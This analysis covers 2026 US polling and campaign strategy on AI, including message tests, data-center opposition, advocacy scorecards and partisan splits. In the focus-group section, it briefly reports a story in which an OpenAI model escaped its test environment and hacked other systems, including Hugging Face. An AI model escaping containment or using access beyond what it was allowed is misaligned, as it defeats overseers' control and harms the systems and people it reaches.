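In a study for a climate coalition, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research tested messages for candidates for governor (*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, 2026). The firm found that a promise of human oversight for decisions about health care, job applications and legal rights raised support for the candidate by 1.9 percentage points. A message about protection from AI scams raised it by 1.7 points, and one about children's safety by 1.3. Two messages against data centers raised it by 0.6 points each.

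The firm published no sample sizes or margins of error for these results, so the gap between 1.3 and 0.6 may be due to chance. The wording could also explain it. Both data-center messages attacked Big Tech in general terms, and one also attacked Trump, which was unlikely to win over his voters.

A specific promise about power costs may win more support than a pause on new data centers. The Center for American Progress (2026), a progressive think tank, found 69.7 percent support for making AI companies pay the full cost of their data centers' power, compared with 58.2 percent for a pause on building new ones. Among Trump voters the figures were 42 and 22 percent, although the survey described both ideas as Democratic proposals. It also tested messages about lowering electricity bills without mentioning AI, which moved House votes toward Democrats by 1.1 to 1.8 points. A candidate who wants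 to talk about bills may therefore gain little by adding AI.

The main evidence on messages about lost jobs is Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), which combines experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the sample script, AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, replies in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis. This objection is strong, because a test of a false forecast can't show how well an honest one would do. The script also promises a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing your home, and those promises might win votes without any mention of AI.

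The best evidence on messages about harm to children comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. Each respondent considered a Republican or Democratic candidate with one position on AI, both chosen at random, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, but not elsewhere.

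Toscano and Stone advise readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their votes. A loyal Republican can truthfully say that a position makes her more likely to vote Republican even if she would have done so anyway. The experiment is better evidence of which positions voters like than of how many votes those positions would change.

None of these groups measured whether warnings about catastrophic risk change votes, but such warnings do change opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), an independent academic study, reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. The study did not measure votes. In a small pilot study by Wilson, an advocate, 79 percent of participants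 said they felt more concerned after about three minutes of reading. This is much weaker evidence, because people asked whether something has just affected them tend to say yes.

Voters who worry about an AI catastrophe rarely make AI a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the online magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2 percent both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. The title is too harsh on the other 25 percent, who may care about AI without ranking it that high, but a campaign can't count on them.

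Policies to prevent an AI catastrophe are much more popular than warnings about one. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favors such rules, and the question mentioned no drawbacks, so few people had a reason to disagree. Voters also faced a harder choice between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, and they preferred the standards by 66 to 21 percent. Candidates can probably support these rules safely even if warnings of extinction win them no votes.

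A message that tested well in one election may not work in another. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed campaigns' own ad experiments from 2018 and 2020 and found that ads that mentioned facts about the candidate tended to have stronger effects in 2018 and in the lower-profile 2020 races, but not in the 2020 presidential race.

### Which message gets people to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI.

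This method forces people to choose even if none of the messages would make them do anything, so it ranks messages but doesn't show how many people would act. With only three messages per theme, one odd line about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental health theme, and badly written lines could have hurt existential risk in the same way. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and thought it was up to them to retrain.

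A British trial had a stronger design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized, preregistered study by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. The researchers measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The results are easier to compare side by side:

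| Message | Votes gained, Blue Rose Research | Rank among six themes, Trippenbach and colleagues | Willingness to act, Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic risk | not tested | 6 | 14 |
| harm to children | 1.3 points | 2 | 38 (harm to relationships) |
| lost jobs | no comparable figure | 1 | 58 |
| data centers | 0.6 points | not tested | 100 (environmental harm) |

The top harm in the British test scored exactly 100, so the scores are probably relative and don't show how many people each message moved. The categories also don't match exactly, since relationship harms include adults' relationships with chatbots, and parents may react much more strongly to a story about a child. Still, catastrophic risk came last in both tests of mobilization.

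Opposition to data centers also goes beyond surveys. Opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the number of organized groups doubled to 833, according to Platformer (2026). By contrast, PauseAI's largest protest up to then, held in London that February, drew about 300 people. The forum post compares this with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since signing a petition is much easier than joining a march. But residents can also see what their signatures might achieve, because a town council has the power to reject a data center and no power to stop a company from training a model.

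The data center issue mobilizes people well but does poorly in Blue Rose's voting test. This may be because a resident who fights a project may already know which party she will vote for, and both candidates may oppose it too.

### Making catastrophe believable

One set of focus groups suggests that campaigners can make catastrophic risk more convincing by raising other concerns first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women rated a script as they listened. The script began with jobs, children, privacy and data centers, then moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposed laws.

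In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe. The warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the consultants replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible.

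The August participants were different people and the consultants had changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. Engagious doesn't name its client or say how many people took part. But the result makes sense, because a real event is easier to believe than a billionaire's prediction about his own product. The consultants also found that participants supported the proposed laws whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation," and some men asked what would restrain China if the United States regulated itself.

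### What the candidates said

Most campaigns that made AI an issue focused on data centers. Between January and early September 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning them, according to MPR News. Races for governor accounted for about $32 million, House races for $8 million and Senate races for $5.3 million. The large share for governors' races makes sense, because states and localities decide where companies may build.

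Republicans and Democrats each benefited from over $20 million of this advertising, but more than half of the spending that helped Republicans was in Georgia. Outside Georgia, Democrats benefited from at least $18 million and Republicans from less than $11 million. Six of the nine ads in Georgia's race for governor accused Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones of corruption over data centers. He lost the Republican runoff in June.

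Both parties promised lower electricity bills and attacked tax breaks for data centers. Democrats also raised environmental objections. Supporters of Sherrod Brown in Ohio called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Republicans criticized big corporations but were more willing to accept construction if companies paid for their own power. Some argued that the country needed data centers to compete with China. Husted, who had promoted data centers as lieutenant governor, introduced a bill to protect customers from higher rates and said his position hadn't really changed.

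After the election, Miller and colleagues listed Democrats who won after campaigning on data centers, including Brown, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Rebecca Cooke, who won a House seat in Wisconsin. Manny Rutinel of Colorado had made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. The list is weak evidence for any message, because the election was a Democratic landslide and some of the winners would probably have won whatever they said about data centers. Greta Joynes, a Republican tech lobbyist, told Politico that "beat China" had not resonated where her party needed it to.

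Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised extinction risk in his victory speech, according to NDTV Profit: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He used the warning against the billionaires who gave it. The Engagious groups suggest this version could work with liberals, who found the executives' warnings fairly convincing. But Ossoff said it after winning, so it doesn't show that the message gained him votes.

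### When one AI law takes the place of another

A politician elected on data centers or chatbots may feel no obligation to regulate frontier models. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about AI risk and often corrects claims about data centers' environmental impact, describes this as a problem of scarce public attention. He thinks voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate the models. Once a data center moratorium passes, voters may decide that their politicians have dealt with AI.

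A moratorium on data centers wouldn't make AI models safer. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by only five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centers elsewhere. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has stopped one of them. A ban would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users.

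The industry can also settle the dispute over electricity with a small concession. Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, already says companies should cover their own costs, and voters prefer that policy to a moratorium. States that adopt it could satisfy many angry voters without requiring any safety audits.

A child-safety message has a similar problem. A legislator who campaigned only on protecting children from chatbots could have voted for the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July without breaking a promise, because the bill blocked new state audit rules but kept state protections for minors.

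People who favor a coalition reply that concern about one AI harm usually increases concern about others, an argument made in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support this for individuals. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, points out that their result does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Even when voters worry about two harms at once, it is harder for a committee to pass bills on both.

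The coalition's best historical example is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content Instagram had shown her. The resulting law covered much more than that harm, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. According to the forum post that tells this story, Britain's AI bill has stalled, so strong public support for child safety hasn't yet produced rules for frontier models there.

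Audits and liability could serve several groups at once. An auditor can test whether a model helps terrorists and whether it encourages a depressed teenager to harm himself. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 70 percent of voters supported liability in each of these cases, and 69 percent supported it if an AI system shut down a power plant. But the law has to name the catastrophic risks. The audits in OpenAI and Common Sense Media's initiative, for example, were about protecting children. Liability is also a weak safeguard against the worst disasters, because a company can't compensate for more damage than it can afford.

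Some opponents of data centers would accept safety rules instead of a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred a local ban to data centers with no AI rules. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose the data center. But that alternative also included job protections such as retraining, so the survey doesn't show how many people wanted the safety standards.

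In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the researcher Anton Leicht warns that a broad movement would probably adopt simplistic demands and confuse the policy debate. AI safety supporters can reduce that risk by asking candidates to commit to a specific audit bill before endorsing them, whatever message the candidates use in public.

### Is it honest to lead with another concern?

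Some supporters campaign on everyday harms although they care most about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend this, arguing that mobilizing people around concerns about jobs and children will create "policy demand" for laws that reduce AI's wider risks. The forum post makes a similar argument but adds that the public should understand the risks and what it is asking for.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks supporters should talk about extinction directly. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that his group has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 have backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to the argument, but weaker evidence about voters, and endorsing a campaign is easier than voting for a law the industry opposes. ControlAI also pays to reach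 a wider audience. One YouTube video it sponsored drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on the group's own channel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The views show that people will watch, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

Masley is most concerned about false claims. He describes a widely read story whose headline blamed a data center's water use for dry taps, although the center's construction caused the problem. He argues that people worried about AI risk shouldn't spread misleading statistics, even to win allies. Exaggerated claims about waste can also convince people that AI is useless, which makes warnings about its power harder to believe.

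Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposes much of the regulation that safety supporters want, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI.

Nearly every campaign tests messages, and doing so isn't dishonest in itself. A candidate who cares about both chatbots and catastrophic risk may reasonably talk about chatbots first. She becomes dishonest if she repeats claims she knows are false, hides her main goal when asked, or tells voters that a data-center ban would prevent a catastrophe. Hiding the goal would also be risky, because supporters have published their strategy and opponents can quote it. The Engagious script avoids the problem because it covers the everyday harms, the catastrophic risks and the proposed laws together. It is too long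 for a 30-second ad, but a group that runs short ads about children can still state all of its aims on its website and in its candidate questionnaires.

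## Can a scorecard or a voting bloc keep up the pressure?

Campaign ads stop on election day, but Congress writes laws during the two years that follow. Advocacy groups try to keep legislators attentive between elections by grading them. A grade matters only if the legislator thinks some voters will act on it. Those voters can be few, because a small group that votes on one issue can outweigh a large majority that barely follows it. AI safety currently has the support of a large majority, but that majority barely follows the issue.

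### The legislator's sum

Before voting on a bill, a legislator can estimate what each choice would cost her at the next election. For each side, she multiplies three numbers:

**votes lost = voters on that side × chance they learn how she voted × share of those who would then switch**

Suppose a district has 300,000 voters. Seventy percent of them want safety audits for AI companies, but only one in 20 of these will hear how she voted, and only 2 percent of those who hear will change their vote over it. Another 5 percent strongly oppose audits and belong to a group that tells them about every vote. Voting against audits costs her 210 votes, and voting for them costs her 3,600. The percentages are invented, but they show how 5 percent of voters can count 17 times as much as 70 percent:

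| Group | Voters | Learn of her vote | Would switch | Votes lost by crossing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority for audits | 210,000 | 5% | 2% | 210 |
| committed minority against audits | 15,000 | 60% | 40% | 3,600 |
| the same majority, after a publicity campaign | 210,000 | 20% | 2% | 840 |
| a committed 2 percent for audits | 6,000 | 60% | 40% | 1,440 |

Supporters would gain less from a publicity campaign that quadruples the majority's knowledge of a legislator's vote than from a committed group of 6,000 people. Most people who learn about the vote still have other reasons to support the legislator. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013) explain that a voter has only one vote to cast on many issues.

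The sum counts only people who would otherwise have voted for her. If half of each group already supports her opponent, every figure in the table halves and the comparison stays the same. But if the entire committed minority already votes for the other party, it has no votes to take away from her.

AI regulation mostly lacks a committed minority of voters opposed to it. About 12 percent of Americans want less AI regulation, and nobody has shown that many of them vote based on the issue. The industry relies on advertising money to make legislators cautious.

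### Do senators change their votes as elections approach?

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate failed to pass wider background checks for gun buyers. Polls showed about 90 percent of Americans favored the wider checks. President Obama said the other side's voters "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time."

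The economists Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi, Francisco Pino and Maurizio Zanardi tested this explanation on Senate votes in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2019). A third of senators face election every two years, so on any bill some senators are close to an election and others are up to six years away. If committed minorities matter, senators who disagree with them should give way near the end of their terms. The economists compared senators in the last two years of a term with their colleagues and with themselves at other times. They took the relevant votes from lists compiled by three advocacy groups.

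| Issue | Individual votes | Who shifted near an election | Shift compared with other senators | Shift compared with the same senator earlier or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guns, 1994–2012 | 1,460 | Democrats, toward gun rights | 7 to 8.5 points | about 10 points |
| environment, 1971–2012 | 37,277 | Republicans, toward protection | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| abortion, 1997–2012 | 4,995 | neither party | none detected | none detected |

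Republican senators were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, and an approaching election moved Democrats roughly a fifth of the way across that gap. Tom Harkin of Iowa, for example, voted for gun rights in one of 11 votes. That vote, in 2008, was the only one of the 11 held in the last two years of his term.

Bouton and colleagues explain the pattern by how many committed supporters each side has. Gun-rights supporters are better organized than people who want gun control and more likely to base their vote on the issue. Environmentalists have no equally committed opponents, because people who dislike environmental rules usually dislike taxes and regulation in general. On abortion, the committed groups are about the same size, so a senator gains nothing by switching sides.

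The shift on guns was about four times as large as the shift on the environment. One likely reason is that the environmental list covers far more votes, including many that few voters would have heard about. A scorecard that rates a handful of well-publicized votes may put more pressure on legislators than one that also rates many obscure votes.

The study found no significant shift among senators who were retiring or held very safe seats. This fits the theory, but the estimates are imprecise, and for retiring Democrats on guns the margin of error is larger than the effect. The theory gets better support from the finding that Democrats shifted only in states with a moderate number of subscribers to gun magazines. Senators could ignore subscribers where there were few of them, and presumably sided with them throughout the term where there were many.

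The Sandy Hook vote is a less clear example. The Intercept (2022) points out that a majority of senators supported the background checks, but the bill failed because it needed 60 votes. The count was 54 to 46. Four Democrats from states with many gun owners voted no, and the Democratic leader joined them for procedural reasons. Even with all five, the bill would have had 59 votes, so the committed minority also needed the Senate's rules and nearly all the Republicans to block it.

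AI safety supporters can take encouragement from the environment and guns, two issues that influence politics even though few people rank them first. In Gallup surveys from 2017, less than 3 percent of Americans named the environment as the country's most important problem, and less than 2 percent named guns. AI's low ranking in polls therefore doesn't rule out influence. Lobbying on guns also cost only about 2 percent of what the finance and insurance industry spent, which suggests that the influence came mostly from votes.

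### Why legislators feared other groups' ratings

The National Rifle Association (NRA) gives politicians letter grades for their votes, statements and answers to a questionnaire. It had about 4 million members in 2012, and politicians believed that many of them would vote based on the grade. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe, who studied decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine, argued in 2019 that it had taught gun owners to see themselves as a distinct group under attack. Members who see themselves that way understand what an F means without an ad to explain it.

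The NRA's grades became less useful as they came to match party labels. Around 2010 the group gave A grades to dozens of Democrats in Congress, and a decade later to almost none. A Democrat who expects an F however she votes has no reason to bargain with the group. In 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader had misspent millions of dollars of its money. But the group's electoral threat hadn't disappeared. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted in 2022 for the most significant federal gun law in almost 30 years, which the NRA opposed, only two were seeking re-election that year.

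The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes and names a "Dirty Dozen," a short list of politicians it will try to defeat. Legislators can check their scores against the public record, and keeping the list short lets a group with limited money afford to carry out its threat. But the scores now split along party lines. Democrats typically average around 90 and Republicans below 15, so most voters learn little from a score that they couldn't guess from the legislator's party.

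The anti-tax pledge comes from Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's group. Signers promise to oppose any increase in income tax rates, and any cut in deductions that lower rates don't offset. Broken pledges are easy to spot, and Republican primary voters punished violators. President George H. W. Bush promised no new taxes, agreed to raise them in 1990 and lost in 1992, though a recession also hurt him. Over time the pledge became harder to enforce, because a group that can't punish most of a party has to excuse it instead. In January 2013, after tax cuts had expired, many signers voted for a deal that restored them for everyone except high earners. Norquist ruled that they had kept their promise because taxes had technically already gone up.

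AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, relies more on money in primaries. The journalist Ryan Cooper, quoted in Common Dreams, credits the Israel lobby with defeating Representatives Jamaal Bowman, Cori Bush and Thomas Massie, although President Trump also opposed Massie. A few defeats like these are a warning to every other incumbent. But many Democratic voters now dislike AIPAC, and it has started to hide its spending. In the Illinois primaries in March 2026, three super PACs with names such as Elect Chicago Women spent $16.1 million of AIPAC's money without revealing the source before the vote, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. Maia Hibbett, an editor at The Intercept, said shortly before the midterms that AIPAC's candidates were still winning more often than not. Many of those candidates would have won without AIPAC's support.

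The crypto company Coinbase founded Stand With Crypto, which grades politicians on their support for the industry. The grades are credible mainly because Fairshake, which Coinbase also funds, can spend millions on the same issue. Fairshake's allies spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Christian Menefee of Texas, who beat Al Green, a fellow sitting Democrat who opposed the GENIUS Act. But a bad grade can help a candidate if voters distrust the group that gave it. In Illinois, an F did little damage to Juliana Stratton, who publicly attacked the "MAGA-backed crypto bros" and won the Senate nomination despite Fairshake's ads.

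### What AI safety supporters already have

Several people and organizations now track politicians on AI, but they measure different things. Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard is the broadest. It covers 537 members and uses votes, bill sponsorships and public statements (*Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade*, 2026). Members score from 1, the most skeptical of AI, to 5, the most enthusiastic. On data centers, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, 2026). The averages are much closer on national security, with Republicans at 4.4 and Democrats at 3.9.

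A scale from skeptic to enthusiast can't identify supporters of AI safety. A senator who wants to build data centers quickly and also audit frontier models would score near the middle, as would a senator with no opinion. The choice of topics also affects how partisan Congress looks. Newsweek found many members between the extremes and some crossing party lines. A reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, tried to record every member's view of AI and found the results strikingly partisan.

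Oz Amram's website is closer to what AI safety supporters need. It gives members of Congress letter grades for what they have said about AI's existential risk. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress with an A or B. Anthropic's model Claude drafted the grades. Amram then checked those of nearly all the senators, but checked the House less thoroughly. Opponents can easily object that Anthropic has a stake in AI policy, though they can check the grades against the statements.

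The bigger weakness is that politicians can make statements without acting on them. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "AI is serious. We do need to make sure that it's done safely." In the same remarks he said that companies didn't need the government to slow them down, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Grading politicians on whether they acknowledge the danger would reward the first remark, although the second is a better guide to how he would vote.

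Demand Progress tracks money instead. At launch, its site AI Money Watch covered all 21 races in which Leading the Future had spent money and the 13 candidates Leading the Future had endorsed. The site helps voters see who paid for an ad that never mentions AI, but it doesn't cover Public First's spending, which voters have as much reason to know about.

Money is also a poor guide to a legislator's views. Leading the Future's network spent $292,419 on ads for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, even though she had called an earlier attempt at preemption "outrageous." In Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, her spokesman says she hadn't sought the endorsement, although she had filled out a questionnaire from the network's nonprofit. Hoyle at first implied criticism of the group, then defended its support.

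Other ratings cover companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, graded eight AI developers on safety and gave few grades above a C (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). A legislator could cite these grades in a hearing, but they don't affect her own re-election.

AI safety supporters have endorsements from Public First and demands from Guardrails Action, but no widely signed pledge like the one against raising taxes. The closest is ControlAI's British campaign, which 112 lawmakers have backed. AI safety groups also have few members, judging by PauseAI's protest of about 300 people. By comparison, the NRA had 4 million members in 2012, an average of more than 9,000 per House district. The local groups fighting data centers are much better organized, but a legislator can satisfy them without regulating frontier AI.

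### What a credible AI scorecard would need

A scorecard needs votes to score, but Congress went home for the midterms without passing any law to regulate AI, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state laws, so that vote barely distinguishes one senator from another. Few members have any other record on AI. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members follow AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*.

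Cosponsorship could fill the gap, since members put their names on bills that never reach a vote. But a scorer has to decide which bills deserve credit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have a federal agency write standards that companies could choose to follow. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information before releasing a frontier model, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). A score that gave equal credit for all three would not show which of these policies a member supports.

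According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan's June draft required incident reports and twice-yearly audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day, but also froze some state laws for three years. An AI safety supporter could reasonably have wanted a vote for or against it. A group that waits until afterward to decide which vote was right will look arbitrary.

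One test voters could understand is whether a bill stops states from requiring more than federal law does. The FRONTIER Act as introduced fails this test, and Trahan's November outline passes. Candidates could pledge to oppose any bill that fails, much as signers of the tax pledge promise to oppose tax increases. A pledge would suit this goal because blocking a bill takes only enough legislators to vote no. It would also share the tax pledge's drawback of ruling out compromise. If Congress someday offered very strict federal audits in exchange for overriding state laws, signers would have to reject a deal that might make people safer.

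A voting bloc needs members in the right districts. Employees of AI companies can donate anywhere, but most can vote only in a few districts around San Francisco and other tech centers, so their votes pose little threat to a committee chair from Kentucky.

An advocacy group needs money between elections to keep up the pressure, because legislators have little reason to worry about a grade from a group they expect to disappear. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, warned that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found new donors. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing, though he was asking for money and so had reason to stress the harm.

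### Can donors stand in for members?

Advertising can win some of the votes that a committed group would supply for free. In a House primary with 80,000 voters, a legislator would lose 960 votes if a committed 5 percent behaved as in the first table. Matching that with advertising would cost about $1.4 million, at the earlier rough estimate of $1,500 per vote gained. Doing so in all 435 districts would cost more than $600 million, and the advertiser would have to spend it again two years later. The $63 million that Public First says it spent on the midterms would cover about 44 districts.

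The comparison is somewhat unfair to donors, who can worry many legislators at once, as Fairshake does, and can move their money to wherever a bill is stuck. But donors can also quit, as Greg Brockman did, and opponents can make them a campaign issue, whereas 4,000 local voters are much harder to attack as outsiders.

Of the factors a legislator weighs, donors can do the most to raise the chance that voters learn how she voted. Ads that named a member's vote on preemption would help, but the two AI networks mostly ran ads that didn't mention AI. Public First could run more ads about these votes with the money it already has, although some of its candidates would rather talk about something else.

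Donors could also pay to recruit members. At $100,000 a year for each organizer, $1.4 million would employ seven people for two years in a single district. These organizers would have to find 4,000 people willing to choose a candidate based on AI safety to reach 5 percent of the district's primary voters. Opponents of data centers have organized quickly because they can see the construction site. Nobody has yet shown that organizers can recruit thousands of people in one district over a danger that isn't tied to a particular place.

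## What are the risks of becoming one party's cause?

An issue is partisan when you can guess someone's view of it from how they vote. If AI safety became partisan, its supporters would struggle to pass a federal law, which needs votes from both parties. Siding with the Democrats has become more tempting since the midterms, because they now have the power to hold hearings and write bills.

### How an issue becomes partisan

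Politicians usually divide by party on an issue before voters do. In a 1997 paper, the political scientist Greg Adams compared congressional votes on abortion with two decades of public surveys. Until the 1980s, Republican voters were slightly more supportive of legal abortion than Democratic voters. Members of Congress had divided by party earlier, and voters slowly came to match them. Most people don't follow an issue closely enough to work out their own position, so they adopt the position of politicians they trust.

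An interest group then deepens the split by giving money and volunteers to the politicians who welcome it. Those politicians move closer to the group, and the others stop expecting its help. This happened to the National Rifle Association when it stopped giving A grades to Democrats.

Arguments also lose force once the parties have split. In 2013 James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus reported experiments in which people read arguments about oil drilling and immigration. When the researchers described the parties as sharply divided, people followed their own party even if the other side had the stronger argument, and they felt more confident in their opinions. If this happened with AI, a well-documented accident would persuade fewer people than it would now.

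AI safety supporters fear that their cause will become partisan, as climate change did. In 1997, 47 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, 41 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said so. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025 with no Democratic votes.

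### Where the parties stood before 2026

Until recently, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50 and 51 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) lists surveys by the University of Maryland, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute that showed similar agreement across parties.

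Republican politicians were divided too. President Trump wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but in June 2025, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove it, and Doug Fiefia later wrote his AI bill in Utah. In November 2025, Weigel described worries about unchecked AI as widespread and "without an anchor in one party."

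In Pew's 2025 survey, Republicans were already far more confident than Democrats that the United States would regulate AI well. Some of that gap probably came from confidence in a Republican president, and it could reverse if a Democrat wins in 2028. Republicans who now trust Washington to handle AI might then distrust a law that hasn't changed.

### How far has opinion split?

In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49 percent of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Since 2023, concern has risen 10 points among Democrats and fallen 10 points among Republicans. Over two years, the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans barely changed.

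Pew found that concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among moderates. We would expect this if people were following their party's leaders, because strong partisans pay the most attention to politics. But Republican concern had already begun to fall in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his support for the industry can't be the whole explanation.

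Surveys from the second half of 2026 show wider gaps on some questions. In the table, Ipsos refers to an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | Ipsos, October |
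| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 | AP-NORC, October |
| oppose a data center in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 | August survey of 1,000 adults |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 | Ipsos, October |
| high risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | Ipsos, October |
| high risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | Ipsos, October |
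| more concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 | Pew, June |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 75% | 68% | 7 | Pew, June |

The questions differ, so the table doesn't show that the gap grew between June and October. Only Pew has asked the same question for years. Of the subjects in the table, inequality divides people most. In Blue Rose Research's video tests, the messages that worked best for Democrats attacked corporations and billionaires. A Democratic candidate may therefore win votes with the message most likely to make AI a partisan issue.

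About eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. The parties differed more over competing with China, which Republicans rated higher, and over the environment, which Democrats rated higher. Supporters of frontier audits can still argue for them in terms that both parties accept.

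Neither party has won clear public trust on AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters said Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent said Republicans, a gap within the margin of error (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). But 84 percent of Republicans chose their own party. When asked to choose, most voters pick the party they already support, even on an issue where the parties' positions are new.

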